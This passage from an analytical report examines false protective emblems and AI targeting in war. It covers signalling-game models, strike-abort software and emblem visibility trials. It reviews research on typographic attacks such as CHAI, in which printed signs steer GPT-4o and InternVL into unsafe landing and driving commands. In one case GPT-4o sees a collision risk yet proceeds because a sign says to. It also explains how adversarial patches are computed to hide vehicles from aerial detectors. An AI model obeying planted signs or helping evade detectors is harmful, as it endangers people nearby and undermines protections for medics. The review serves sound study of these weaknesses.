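Comparing expected losses leads to the same advice. If L is nine times D, attacking a marked vehicle has the lower expected loss only when the probability that its sign is false exceeds 90%. For a flagged vehicle, that probability is 15% in the first column and 67% in the second, so neither alarm would justify an attack even if expected loss were the only consideration. An alarm would make attacking the option with the lower expected loss only if more than a third of all marked vehicles were false.

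### What better detectors change

A detector can also reduce faking. In the game above, if L is nine times D, false vehicles level off at a third of all marked vehicles instead of 90%, because the receiver starts attacking flagged vehicles once the false share passes a third. This works only if the expected cost of faking is at least a tenth of the gain. Below that, the 10% chance of slipping past the detector is enough to make faking worthwhile. Real ambulances benefit most, since the receiver attacks them only after a false alarm and at least 95% get through. Without the detector, only one in five got through when the expected cost of faking was a fifth of the gain.

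*Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024) has a comparable cut-off for applicants who can fake their qualifications. Above a certain probability of detection, no one fakes them. At lower but still positive probabilities, the only applicants who do are those whose initial similarity to the desired profile falls in a middle range. This suggests that a van is more likely than a tank to be disguised as an ambulance.

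Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) developed a more general version in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. Their sender is one of two types and sends one of two messages. A detector is more likely to give an alarm when the message is false than when it is true. The receiver sees the message and any alarm, then guesses the sender's type. The deception is called "leaky" because a false message can trigger the alarm.

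The paper's worked example concerns network defence. The defender mixes honeypots, which are decoy computers, with real production systems and can disguise either as the other. The attacker has a detector that catches 90% of disguises and raises a false alarm on 30% of undisguised systems. If honeypots make up less than 19% of the network, the attacker does best to ignore the alarms and attack everything. Above 67%, he does best to attack nothing. The alarms affect his choice only between these limits. Better detectors widen this middle range, and in numerical experiments they never left the receiver of the signal, here the attacker, worse off. Among detectors of equal quality, the receiver did best with one that missed deceptions at the same rate as it raised false alarms.

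The deceiver sometimes gains from a better detector too. When 10% of the systems are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector attacks everything, which is disastrous for the production systems. An attacker with a good detector heeds its alarms and attacks less often. Similarly, an air defence unit that had stopped believing red crosses might start to spare vehicles that pass the check if it had a better detector. This would help real ambulances and the few impostors that also pass.

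Another finding that does not carry over to emblems concerns how detectors affect senders' honesty. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector "aggressive" if the share of deceptions it catches is larger than the share of honest messages it correctly clears, and "conservative" if it is smaller. Aggressive detectors lead senders to tell the truth at least half the time, and conservative ones at most half. By their formula for the middle range, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a detector that catches 90% of deceptions and wrongly flags 5% of honest messages would lead to truthful messages about 10% of the time. Changing those rates to 95% and 10% would raise that to about 90%. In the abstract of the earlier *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017), Pawlick and Zhu had stated that evidence forces mostly truthful behaviour, without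 limiting the claim to aggressive detectors.

The jump from 10% to 90% occurs because both types of sender in the model want the receiver to guess wrong. A medic wants the receiver to guess right, so the detector's tuning gives the medic no reason to pose as a soldier. The result about ignoring alarms does not depend on senders wanting a wrong guess, because it follows from the receiver's own stakes and starting odds, as in the ambulance calculation.

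### Giving an easily faked sign less weight

A defender can also rely less on the sign. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who wants to know a hidden quality but sees only a signal that people can inflate. How much they inflate it depends on their skill and on the weight the decision-maker gives it. A naive decision-maker gives it a weight of 1, which would be right if nobody manipulated it. In the paper's main example, re-estimating the weight from fresh data until it stops changing leads to about 0.68, but the most accurate rule uses only 0.59. By their formula, with the rest of the rule set optimally, the average squared error is 0.29 at a weight of 0.59, 0.32 at 0.68, and 1 at full weight, the same as ignoring the signal.

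The lower weight of 0.59 is hard to maintain because, once the decision-maker uses it, people manipulate the signal less. The signal then becomes more informative, and new data suggest a weight of 0.74. Software that retrained itself on recent data would therefore drift back towards giving the signal too much weight.

Frankel and Kartik also describe a case in which manipulation loses no information, because senders of higher quality can send a higher signal more easily. Painting a red cross is as easy for an ammunition crew as for an ambulance crew, so the emblem meets this condition only if punishment or authentication makes using it harder or riskier for the ammunition crew. A gun crew also cannot give a vehicle 59% of its protection, so the advice better suits graded decisions, such as how close a marked convoy may come before somebody inspects it.

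### Punishment over a long war

In a single encounter, c is whatever the deceiver expects to pay later. A longer war allows the victim to impose that cost. Suppose each side respects the other's emblems until it detects a fake, and never again afterwards. A side that fakes once gains g immediately and loses ℓ in every later month, because its own medics have lost their protection. If the enemy notices and correctly attributes the fake with probability d, and each month counts for δ times as much as the month before, restraint pays while

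g < dδℓ/(1 − δ).

When δ is 0.9 and detection is certain, a fake is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds nine months of losses. If the enemy identifies only half the fakes, the gain has to exceed only four and a half months of losses. A false signal that only software receives and nobody later investigates lowers d, the chance of detection, and so weakens the deterrent.

Morrow models the laws of war along these lines. States agree before a war not to use certain strategies, and a violation by either side frees both to use them. He stresses "noise", the difficulty of knowing what the other side has done. In the 10-in-1,000 case, for example, a side that retaliated for every alarm from the detector would punish an honest enemy 85% of the time.

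Morrow later tested his theory in *Order within Anarchy* (2014). According to Chilton's review, *Gaming the Laws of War*, the data cover pairs of opposing states in interstate wars from 1899 to 1991, with compliance rated on nine issues. When both states had ratified the relevant treaty, they complied more but also retaliated in kind more often. Compliance also varied with how much scope individual soldiers had to break the rules on their own, which suggests that emblems are more open to abuse, since a soldier can paint a cross without orders.

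First violations tended to come early in a war. The simple formula implies they would be more likely near the end, when there is little future protection left to lose. Perhaps states that never intended to comply break the rules at once. Chilton doubts how far the findings apply to future wars, because nearly every state has now ratified the main treaties. The data also exclude wars within states, which have become more common than wars between them, and he gives this as a second reason for doubt.

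A record of honest signals can also set up a later deception. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) models receivers who do not know how much a sender minds lying. While receivers are learning this, every type of sender mixes truth and lies. The less scrupulous types lie with certainty only when receivers are almost sure that the sender is the most scrupulous type. By analogy, an army could gain the most from its first falsely marked ambulance after a year of marking only real ones.

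### One deception, copied across a fleet

When people commit perfidy, someone must be willing to carry out each act. The Lieber Institute article points out that an AI-enabled force can instead repeat a successful spoof across a whole fleet, which is most effective against a defender whose systems share a base model.

Suppose the 100 false vehicles in the earlier example arrive one after another. Each new trick has a 10% chance of getting past the detector, and once one works, every later vehicle copies it. On average, the detector catches 9 vehicles before one gets through, and the remaining 91 all pass. It also flags 45 genuine vehicles, so the defender sees 54 alarms, 9 of them correct. With only 10 false vehicles and no copying, the defender saw 58.5 alarms, also with 9 correct. The defender could hardly tell the two situations apart from the alarms alone, but the share of false vehicles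 among those that pass has risen from 0.1% to almost 10%.

This calculation assumes that the attacker sees which vehicles pass and that the defender never corrects the model. Both assumptions favor the attacker, and either may be wrong. If defenders catch one impostor that passed the check and work out how it did so, they too can copy what they learn to every system in the fleet. But to find such an impostor, they have to examine some of the vehicles that the detector cleared.

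### Assumptions behind the results

The results for detectors depend heavily on error rates staying fixed. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), which restates the leaky-deception model, assumes that neither player can control the probability of an alarm. But an enemy who designs an attack around a known detector has at least some control over it. The copied trick shows that the catch rate can then quickly fall from 90% to 9%.

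The basic game also allows only two responses, attacking and holding fire. Suppose an inspection would settle the question, with a fifth of the loss from sparing an impostor. If L is again nine times D, inspecting has a smaller expected loss than holding fire once f passes 20%, whereas attacking does so only above 90%. A defender who can stop and inspect vehicles may therefore never face the choice that produces the compliance paradox, though there may be no time to inspect a fast aircraft.

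All the thresholds require measuring dead patients and lost air defence batteries on a single scale of harm. People disagree about the ratio of L to D, and the threshold rises with it, from 50% when the two are equal to 99% when L is 99 times D.

The receiver also has to know f, which an army in the field would have to estimate, and random inspections would help. If the army inspected 100 vehicles at random and found no false ones, it could be about 95% confident that f was below 3%, provided that impostors had not learned to avoid the checkpoints.

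## Experiments on whether AI can read protected signs, and be misled by them

The signalling game assumed that the receiver sees the cross on every vehicle that shows one. Very little published work tests whether software can see it. Better evidence exists on how emblems look through different sensors, mostly from trials with human observers, and on how written signs mislead models that interpret both images and text.

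### Software that marks red crosses

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021, revised 2023), Devitt, Scholz and colleagues ran a standard object detector, Faster R-CNN, on video of a mobile military hospital. It drew labelled boxes around tents, trucks and the red crosses on them. When the box around a cross lay inside the box around a tent, a simple rule could infer that the cross was on the tent. In related trials, engineers used a classifier to mark signs of surrender, such as a white flag, or raised hands with a rifle lying apart from the person.

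The paper illustrates both with selected images but gives no accuracy figures, so it is unknown how many crosses the detector missed, how often it mistook something else for a cross, or how much distance, smoke and dirt affected it. The images also don't show whether a cross is genuine, because a false cross can look identical to a real one and a detector that works properly puts the same box around either.

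Devitt and colleagues suggest that such software could have saved medical workers in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition struck hospitals in the mistaken belief that they were military targets. Whether it would have done so depends on what the attackers' sensors recorded. They also point out that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor, and software that receives the same image has the same problem.

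### A weapon that can only refuse

The idea behind the detector, "minimally just" AI or MinAI, comes from Galliott and Scholz's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018). A person selects the target as usual. Software in the weapon then searches the target area for protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender, and aborts the strike if it finds one that the targeting staff did not expect. The software does not choose targets or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as a "maximally just" system would have to.

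Devitt and colleagues tabulate the possible errors. A strike goes ahead only if the operator and the machine both perceive no protection. If each recognises 80% of genuine emblems and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. But either one can also stop a strike by accepting a false emblem. If each accepts half of all false emblems, three-quarters of impostors escape attack. Real hospitals benefit less if the operator and the machine see the same blurred image and tend to miss the same emblems.

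One objection is that enemies would paint crosses on military targets. Galliott and Scholz reply that armed forces could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that each attempt would lead them to watch more closely for the next through wide-area surveillance. They also limit the weapon to reacting to *unexpected* emblems, so it does not override the judgment of staff who have already seen a cross on an ammunition depot and concluded that it is false.

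This helps against a false cross that has been up for a while, but not against one that a crew unrolls after the staff last looked, since the weapon would abort. Checking with the Red Cross is also not fully conclusive, because military medical units use the emblem too and need not have told the enemy where they are. A site missing from the list may still be genuine, and if the staff wrongly dismiss its emblem, they also switch off the weapon's safeguard for that site.

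Devitt and colleagues consider a tank with a red cross on its side. They expect good software to recognise both the tank's silhouette and the cross, and to detect that the two conflict. Satellite images showing military forces nearby, or the absence of an official beacon, would be further reasons to doubt the cross.

However, a tank is easier to tell from an ambulance than some other armoured vehicles are. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of two British FV434 armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics, that look almost the same except for small emblems on the medics' vehicle. Armies also use the M113 and the Boxer in both medical and non-medical roles. Software that relies on the cross to identify such vehicles will accept a false one, but relying on the silhouette instead would make it reject a real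 ambulance.

There is no known public dataset or benchmark for emblem recognition, although armed forces may have unpublished ones. Galliott and Scholz called for open Red Cross imagery in 2018. In 2024 Hinck and colleagues proposed collecting training data from sources such as internet videos, films and video games. In 2026 Just Security urged the ICRC to set up a working group on training data and standards. These repeated calls suggest that no shared resource is in wide use.

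### Why a painted cross can disappear

Between June 1989 and April 1990 the ICRC ran trials, mostly with the Swiss armed forces, to find out how far away people could recognise the emblem (Cauderay, 1990, *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports*). In weather so good that it occurs on only about one day in five, observers in the air could no longer recognise a 5-metre flag at 3,000 metres. They could not see a 1-metre cross on an ambulance even at 1,000 metres, the shortest distance in that test. Observers on the ground could recognise emblems more than a metre across at 400 metres, but armbands and marked helmets only at 100 metres.

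The aerial observers looked down at an angle of about 20 degrees, so a flag lying flat on a lawn appeared about a third as tall as it was wide.

Cameras have improved since 1990, but a small emblem can still cover only a few pixels. Suppose a drone's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 400 metres of ground. A 7-metre truck spans about 34 pixels, a 1-metre cross on its roof about 5, and each arm of the cross fewer than 2. Software might recognise the truck but have very few pixels from which to recognise the cross. A zoom lens solves this only if a person or program has a reason to look more closely.

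The flashing blue light has a similar weakness. In the Swiss trials, observers could clearly identify a helicopter at 3 kilometres by day, but its blue light without error only at 1 to 1.5 kilometres. At dusk and at night, they recognised the light at up to 10 kilometres.

Hinck and colleagues note that image noise, bad weather and partial occlusion may also cause an optical system to miss an emblem. An open door or a fold in a tent can break up the shape of a cross.

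Thermal cameras register heat instead of colour, so red and white paint at the same temperature look alike in their images. In the ICRC's trials, observers using a thermal camera from 50 metres away could see test boards but none of the crosses on them, and engine heat masked the emblem on ambulances. Image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, clearly showed the painted crosses on one ambulance at 50 metres but not the fluorescent sticker on another.

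The ICRC later tried adhesive tape that reflects heat differently from its background. The tape works best when it faces the sky. *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) describes trials between 1993 and 1995. Aircraft crews flew over a building with four taped flags on its roof, from 2 to 10 metres across, and the crosses showed up on thermal film by day and by night. Visibility still depended on size, and a film of dew made the crosses fainter. On a lifeboat in the rain, small taped crosses were hard to identify even by day.

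Some weapons already select targets by features that a painted cross does not change enough to matter. Hinck and colleagues describe the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which searches for targets by itself and attacks without human confirmation. It attacks only objects that match on two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. A painted cross would therefore protect neither a real ambulance nor a vehicle falsely marked as one.

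Where a sensor does register emblems, software might recognise false ones more reliably than genuine ones, though nobody appears to have compared the two. A forger can put up a large, clean cross at the angle the enemy sees best, and can use thermal tape too, while a real ambulance may have a small, muddy cross because its crew is busy with other work.

### What a test of emblem recognition would have to include

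Testing before deployment could reveal such failures, but Just Security argues that US procedures do not include checks for them. Its argument relies on Defense Department policy and on what the models' training data appear to contain, so it may overlook unpublished tests. Just Security says this omission breaches the duty under Article 57 of the Protocol to take feasible precautions. It proposes a pass/fail test in which a targeting algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also have to certify that a system had been validated for local conditions, because training data from one region may cause errors in another.

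A system that never recommends a strike on anything would pass this test. So would one that spares every ammunition truck with a cross on it. To cover counterfeits, testers would need to vary the vehicle and the emblem separately:

| Vehicle in the test | Desired response | Fault the case can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine ambulance, emblem visible | No strike recommendation | The system ignores emblems |
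| Genuine ambulance, emblem hidden or too small to read | No strike recommendation; look again | The system treats a missing emblem as proof of military use |
| Ammunition truck with a false emblem | Hold, and seek other evidence | The system accepts any emblem as proof |
| The same truck without an emblem | Normal targeting review | The system avoids every truck |

The third case is hard to score. If the image contains no sign of forgery, software that recommends a strike is probably correct only by chance, and the same recommendation would endanger a real ambulance. The test should therefore supply other evidence, such as registry entries, radio messages and the vehicle's earlier movements. In some trials, the forger should control part of that evidence too, as in the convoy case. People who know how the system works should also design some of the forgeries.

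A single pass or fail would not show the balance between the two kinds of error. Testers would need about 300 independent trials without a miss to be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of genuine emblems, and they would have to repeat the trials for each sensor and range of distances. Testing only for the Geneva emblems would leave out aid organisations' logos, such as those on the World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in April 2024.

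### Misleading words in the scene

A vision-language model takes an image and a question or instruction in words, and answers in words, whereas an object detector such as Faster R-CNN assigns labels from a fixed list. A vision-language model can also read text in the image, so a deceiver can try to influence its answer with a written sign. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) traces how these attacks developed. Cheng and colleagues showed that words placed at random in digital images disrupted the models' answers. Qraitem and colleagues used a second model to write misleading text with a supporting sentence, and put it in white space above or below the picture. A later method, SceneTAP, used a model to choose both the words and where to put them in the scene, which made physical signs practical. These methods tailored each attack to one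 image, but someone who puts up a real sign rarely knows exactly what the camera will record.

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", searches for one sign that works across many views of a scene. A language model proposes phrases and receives feedback on which succeeded, and an optimiser then selects the sign's wording and appearance together. The attacker can query the target model and knows its task and instructions, but not its internal workings.

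Burbano and colleagues tested two models, GPT-4o from OpenAI and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide what to do at a crossing with pedestrians on it, and a drone had to find a particular police car. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images the researchers had not used to design the sign.

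| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a landing roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drive at a crossing | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Find a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so at the crossing the sign raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but was easier to mislead. The researchers attribute this to its better text recognition, which suggests that false signs could more easily mislead models that read text better.

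CHAI's signs also worked better than SceneTAP's on the original images. With GPT-4o, CHAI succeeded 73% of the time in the landing task and 92% in the police-car task, compared with 6% and 77% for SceneTAP. The CHAI paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for the police-car task, but the highest rate in its results tables is 92.5%.

In a simulated flight, a drone that had always landed on the safe roof landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs after the researchers added a sign there. They also printed signs for a small robotic vehicle whose path another vehicle was blocking. Given photographs from the vehicle's camera, GPT-4o issued the command to proceed 4% of the time without a sign and 88% with one on the obstacle. For InternVL the figures were 17% and 54%. One GPT-4o answer noted a possible collision but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested it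 was safe.

These rates apply to general-purpose models from 2024, and newer or specially trained ones may behave differently. The landing and police-car images came from simulators, and the physical trial used a small test vehicle. The researchers did not test a defence. They discuss filtering out text, but note that a vehicle may need to follow a sign held up by a road worker. Authentication avoids that problem only where trusted sources can be specified in advance, which is hard on a public street or in a disaster zone.

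### From a false police car to a false ambulance

The police-car task comes closest to a test of false medical status, because the sign is used to identify the vehicle rather than to give an order. In the paper's example, a drone searches for a missing Santa Cruz police patrol car and finds an unmarked police cruiser and a black civilian sports car. Without a sign, the model rejects both cars. It rejects the cruiser because no markings show which force it belongs to. After the researchers put the department's name on the sports car, the model accepts it as the patrol car and cites the writing as the reason.

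This result weakens the argument that software would detect a mismatch between a tank and its red cross, because the model followed the label even though the sports car's shape was visible. The label needed little visual refinement. With GPT-4o, poorly chosen words never succeeded at this task, but well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded in 87% of attempts, and optimising their appearance as well raised this to 92%.

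The experiment does not show whether a false protected emblem would mislead a military system. The sign used words, whereas a red cross is a symbol that a military detector may have learned as a separate class or not at all. The model was looking for a police car, so accepting the label completed its task. A targeting system usually looks for military objects, so a false ambulance marking succeeds only if it makes the system discard one. The researchers also did not test how often the model rejected properly marked patrol cars, the equivalent of failing to recognize a real ambulance. It is also unclear whether any armed force uses a vision-language model to label camera images.

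No known published experiment tests false medical status. Researchers could test it directly by photographing the same model of truck in military and medical service, each with no marking, with a red cross and with the word "ambulance". They could take the photographs at several distances with both ordinary and thermal cameras, give them to an object detector and a vision-language model, and record the recommendation as well as the label. Comparing results for the military truck with and without the cross would measure how much protection a forger gains. The same comparison for the medical truck would measure how much protection a real crew loses when the software cannot make out its emblem.

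## Experiments on hiding and altering objects in overhead images

The signs that misled GPT-4o worked because the model could read them, whereas an adversarial patch is a printed pattern that need not mean anything to a person. Most overhead experiments use a patch to make software overlook a vehicle, which is camouflage and normally a lawful ruse. The results are still relevant to false emblems because a pattern designed to be labeled as protected would also have to work after being printed and photographed from the air, and on a model that the deceiver may never have examined.

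### How a patch arises

Several of these studies attack YOLOv3, a detector that proposes many boxes in an image and gives each an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold, such as 0.5. To hide a car, an attacker has to lower the score of every box that fits the car to below the threshold.

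The attacker begins with random colours, pastes the pattern into photographs of cars and runs the detector. From the detector's internal calculations, a program works out how a small change to each colour would move the score, and shifts the colours in the direction that lowers it. This cycle repeats many times, and only the pattern changes, never the detector. A pattern fitted to one photograph might fail as soon as the camera moved, so the program varies the pattern's size, angle and brightness at random from round to round. In general form, the attacker looks for the pattern P with the smallest value of

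(average of S(P, t) over conditions t) + a·N(P) + b·V(P).

S(P, t) is the highest objectness score in the image when the pattern appears under conditions t. N(P) is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and V(P) is a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which printing and distance would blur. The weights a and b set how much each penalty counts. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used an objective of this kind to hide cars, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) adopted it.

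The penalty for abrupt detail also affects how well the attack works on screen. One of Woo and Lee's patches lowered objectness scores by 33% without the penalty and by about 80% with the penalty at a moderate weight. At a very heavy weight, the reduction was only 47% because the pattern had become almost a single colour.

### From a printed turtle to patches seen from above

Early attacks changed the pixels of an image file. Kurakin and colleagues then printed altered images and photographed them with a phone. The prints still misled a classifier, though less often than the altered files did. Sharif and colleagues (2016) printed spectacle frames that deceived face-recognition systems, using a design method that penalised unprintable colours and abrupt detail.

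Athalye and colleagues (2017) added the averaging over viewing conditions. Their best-known demonstration is the 3D-printed turtle on which Kwik's figurine case is based, whose computed surface pattern misled the classifier from most angles. Brown and colleagues (2017) computed a standalone patch that could push a classifier towards a chosen label in almost any scene. Thys and colleagues (2019) made a cardboard patch that hid the person holding it from a detector.

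The turtle received a label the researchers had chosen, whereas the cardboard patch made a person disappear from the detector's output. Overhead research has mostly tried to make objects disappear. The first overhead studies, by Czaja and colleagues (2018) and den Hollander and colleagues (2020), were entirely digital. As Du and colleagues point out, neither group printed its patches and photographed them from the air.

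Du and colleagues fitted printed patches to real cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. In one example, the detection scores for two parked cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396, low enough for a detector with a threshold of 0.5 to miss them.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes patches meant to hide aircraft, and *CBA* (2023) moves the pattern to the background so that nobody has to cover the aircraft.

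### On the roof or around the car

Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof, three strips on the ground around the car, and two strips along its sides. Their detector was a YOLOv3 model trained first on general photographs and then on more than 25,000 overhead images of cars. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the model, including its internal parameters, so their results estimate the most damage such patches could do.

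The main measure in the digital tests is the average objectness reduction rate. If a car scores s without the patch and s′ with it, the reduction is (s − s′)/s, averaged over all cars in the test images. Woo and Lee also report mean average precision, which combines how many cars the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. This was 56.22% without a patch. The random patches in the table show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the scene with any pattern.

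| Placement | Score reduction, computed patch | Score reduction, random patch | Precision, computed patch | Precision, random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% | 20.01% |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| Along two sides | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% | 39.65% |

Nobody can film the same moment outdoors both with and without a patch, so physical tests compare average scores. The objectness score ratio is a car's mean score over all frames with the patch divided by its mean score over all frames without it. A lower ratio means a stronger attack, and a reduction of 85% corresponds roughly to a ratio of 0.15.

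In the street filmed from the building, the roof patch left between 19.7% and 34.3% of the score, about the same as in the digital test, where it left 27%. The surrounding patch was the most effective of the three in the digital test, but in the street it left 42.9% of the score on a grey car and 74.8% on a white one.

Woo and Lee explain the reversal by what each patch disturbs. The surrounding strips alter the context that the detector associates with a car, such as road texture and shadow. Software places the strips exactly in digital images, but on a real street they can lie slightly out of line or be partly hidden, and a change of viewpoint alters how they appear next to the car. The roof patch moves with the car and stays visible from above. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not isolate the cause, for example by shifting the strips slightly in the digital images.

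The choice of measure also contributes. Lower precision means a stronger attack, and by that measure the roof patch was already slightly ahead in the digital tests (5.98% against 7.46%), so the ranking reverses only for objectness scores. The choice of measure also affects the result for weather. Woo and Lee conclude that adding simulated rain, fog and snow while computing a patch does not help, because it reduced the drop in objectness for all three placements. But judged by precision, the weather-trained patch was stronger in all six comparisons they report.

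The outdoor evidence also predates Woo and Lee's 2026 paper. All eleven score ratios, and the total number of video frames at each site, match those in a study by Du and colleagues, which Woo and Lee cite in the caption of their results table. The 2026 paper therefore adds digital tests but no second outdoor trial, and the reversal depends on one measurement of the surrounding patch on each of two cars.

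The roof patch was less consistent in the car park that the drone filmed, where the ratio was 0.208 for a blue car, 0.509 for the grey one and 0.746 for the white one. At 0.746, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still score 0.67, and the detector would find it. The outdoor trial also had no car with a random printed pattern for comparison. In Du and colleagues' digital test of the same car park, random roof patches alone cut scores by 51%. The two measures are averaged differently, but the computed patch seems to have done no better on the grey and white cars than random patches did in the digital test.

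Both papers discuss satellite images, but this evidence hardly applies to them. The roof patch was just under 1.2 metres long. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, it would span about four pixels, too few to show most of the pattern.

### Decals compared with an ordinary decal

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera supply the missing comparison in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026). They computed decals for the roofs and cargo beds of vehicles in a simulated city, then tested the decals in 2,534 views of three vehicles not used to compute the pattern. An attack succeeded if a model located the vehicle in the clean image but not in the image with the decal. They subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size from that of the computed decal.

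Subtracting the ordinary decal's success rate removes much of the apparent effect. Against four detectors, the computed decals succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases, but the ordinary decal succeeded in 1.1% to 4.9%. The largest net effect on any detector was 2.6 percentage points. Segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, were more vulnerable, with net effects in the main comparison ranging from about 1 point to almost 60, depending on the model.

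An added object can even improve the software's results. One model often missed part of a box truck's plain white body, but adding a grey square to the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of the images.

In images of the vehicles taken from almost directly above, the decal succeeded against a segmentation model called SegFormer-B0 in 69% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. From higher up, each pixel covers more of the decal and averages away its detail. Den Hollander and colleagues had also found that their patches became less effective with distance. A longer lens restores some of the detail, so these heights do not apply directly to other cameras.

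Decals were also less effective when they had to work for every vehicle and view. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate decal for each of 24 views. All 24 succeeded, even when limited to printable colours, and they removed 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single decal designed for all vehicles and views succeeded in 42% of these cases and removed only 3% of the pixels outside its own area. A picture of a vanished vehicle may therefore show a decal made for that one view, which an attacker could not prepare without knowing where the camera would be.

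The researchers tested the decals physically by putting printed ones on two die-cast model vehicles and photographing them from close up, so that the vehicles covered about as many pixels as real ones would from the air. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, from which the researchers calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is below 13.3%.

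This is weak evidence that the decals fail in print. At the simulated rate of 12.1%, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions. If results from the same position tend to match, the evidence is closer to that from seven independent attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues state that the limit applies to their models and can't be extended to full-size vehicles outdoors.

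Shrestha and colleagues cite two studies as evidence of a gap between digital and physical results. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* tested physical patches in desert scenes. They say it concluded that such attacks are much harder to carry out than earlier work had suggested. The second study, by Woo and Lee, uses outdoor measurements from Du and colleagues, whose trial Shrestha and colleagues cite elsewhere as evidence that patches do work outdoors.

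### Painting the whole vehicle

A patch on a vehicle's roof is out of view when the camera is low. Camouflage that covers most of the vehicle stays visible, but its pattern has to work on curved surfaces and from every side. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) build a 3D model of a car from photographs and separate the colour of its surface from the light falling on it, so they can compute how a pattern would look at another time of day. Their program also focuses more on the combinations of angle, distance and light at which the camouflage keeps failing.

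The simulations covered views from ground level to directly overhead, at distances of 5 to 20 metres. Average precision across six detectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the physical test, stickers on a 1:24 model car lowered YOLOv3's precision from 0.91 to 0.28. The stickers worked best in normal light, where precision was 0.18, and least well in low light, where it was 0.36.

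The trial did not include an ordinary bright paint job for comparison, but precision was still 0.83 with the weakest rival camouflage, which suggests that unusual paint alone explains little of the drop. The cameras were 20 to 50 centimetres from the model car, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real one. Those distances are more relevant to a small drone on its final approach than to a surveillance aircraft.

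Laying tyres on a parked aircraft or painting an aircraft on tarmac requires no knowledge of the enemy's software. Computed camouflage relies on the details of the model used to design it, so its usefulness depends more on whether it also works on other models.

### Models the attacker has never examined

Du and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, partly because a defender may use open-source software or the attacker may capture and analyse a system. An attacker without this knowledge can compute the pattern on a substitute model, but it may not work on the real detector.

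Lou and colleagues' camouflage transferred well to conventional detectors. They computed it on YOLOv3 alone, yet it cut the precision of four of the five other detectors to below 0.06, and that of the fifth from 0.73 to 0.25. It had much less effect on two larger models trained on broader data. DINO's precision fell from 0.90 to 0.74, and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. These models kept 83% and 72% of their precision, although the paper describes them as effectively compromised. All these results come from simulation, since the model-car trial used only YOLOv3.

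Newer detectors are not necessarily safer. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, how well the decals transferred between models followed no obvious order. They computed the decals with full access to SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet. The largest net effect was on DeepLabv3-R101, an unrelated segmentation model they had not used to compute the decals, while SegFormer-B2, a close relative of SegFormer-B0, was barely affected. The effect on RetinaNet was only about 2 percentage points. They also tested CLIPSeg, which looks for whatever a written prompt describes. With the prompt "a car", an ordinary decal made it lose the vehicle in a third of cases, and a computed one in up to 56%.

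A failed attack does not prove that a model is resistant. When the researchers first attacked UPerNet-Swin-T, a model with a different internal design, the decal did no better than the ordinary one. They then found a fault in the program that computed the decal, and fixing it raised the net effect from 0.2 to 5.6 percentage points. Anyone testing a military system for such weaknesses could make the same mistake and certify a vulnerable system as safe.

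Woo and Lee tested only one detector, so their study doesn't show whether the results hold for others. None of the experiments described here used a military detector, and someone using patches in a war would get little feedback on whether they worked. If an enemy drone does not attack a patched vehicle, it may have failed to detect the vehicle, or its operator may have chosen another target.

### Why radar images are harder to alter

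Printed colours have almost no effect on synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A typical SAR classifier takes a small image of one vehicle and picks its type from a fixed list. In a digital attack, a program calculates how each pixel's brightness affects the score for the correct type, then changes many pixels slightly until another type scores higher. The altered image can look normal to an analyst, partly because SAR images are grainy.

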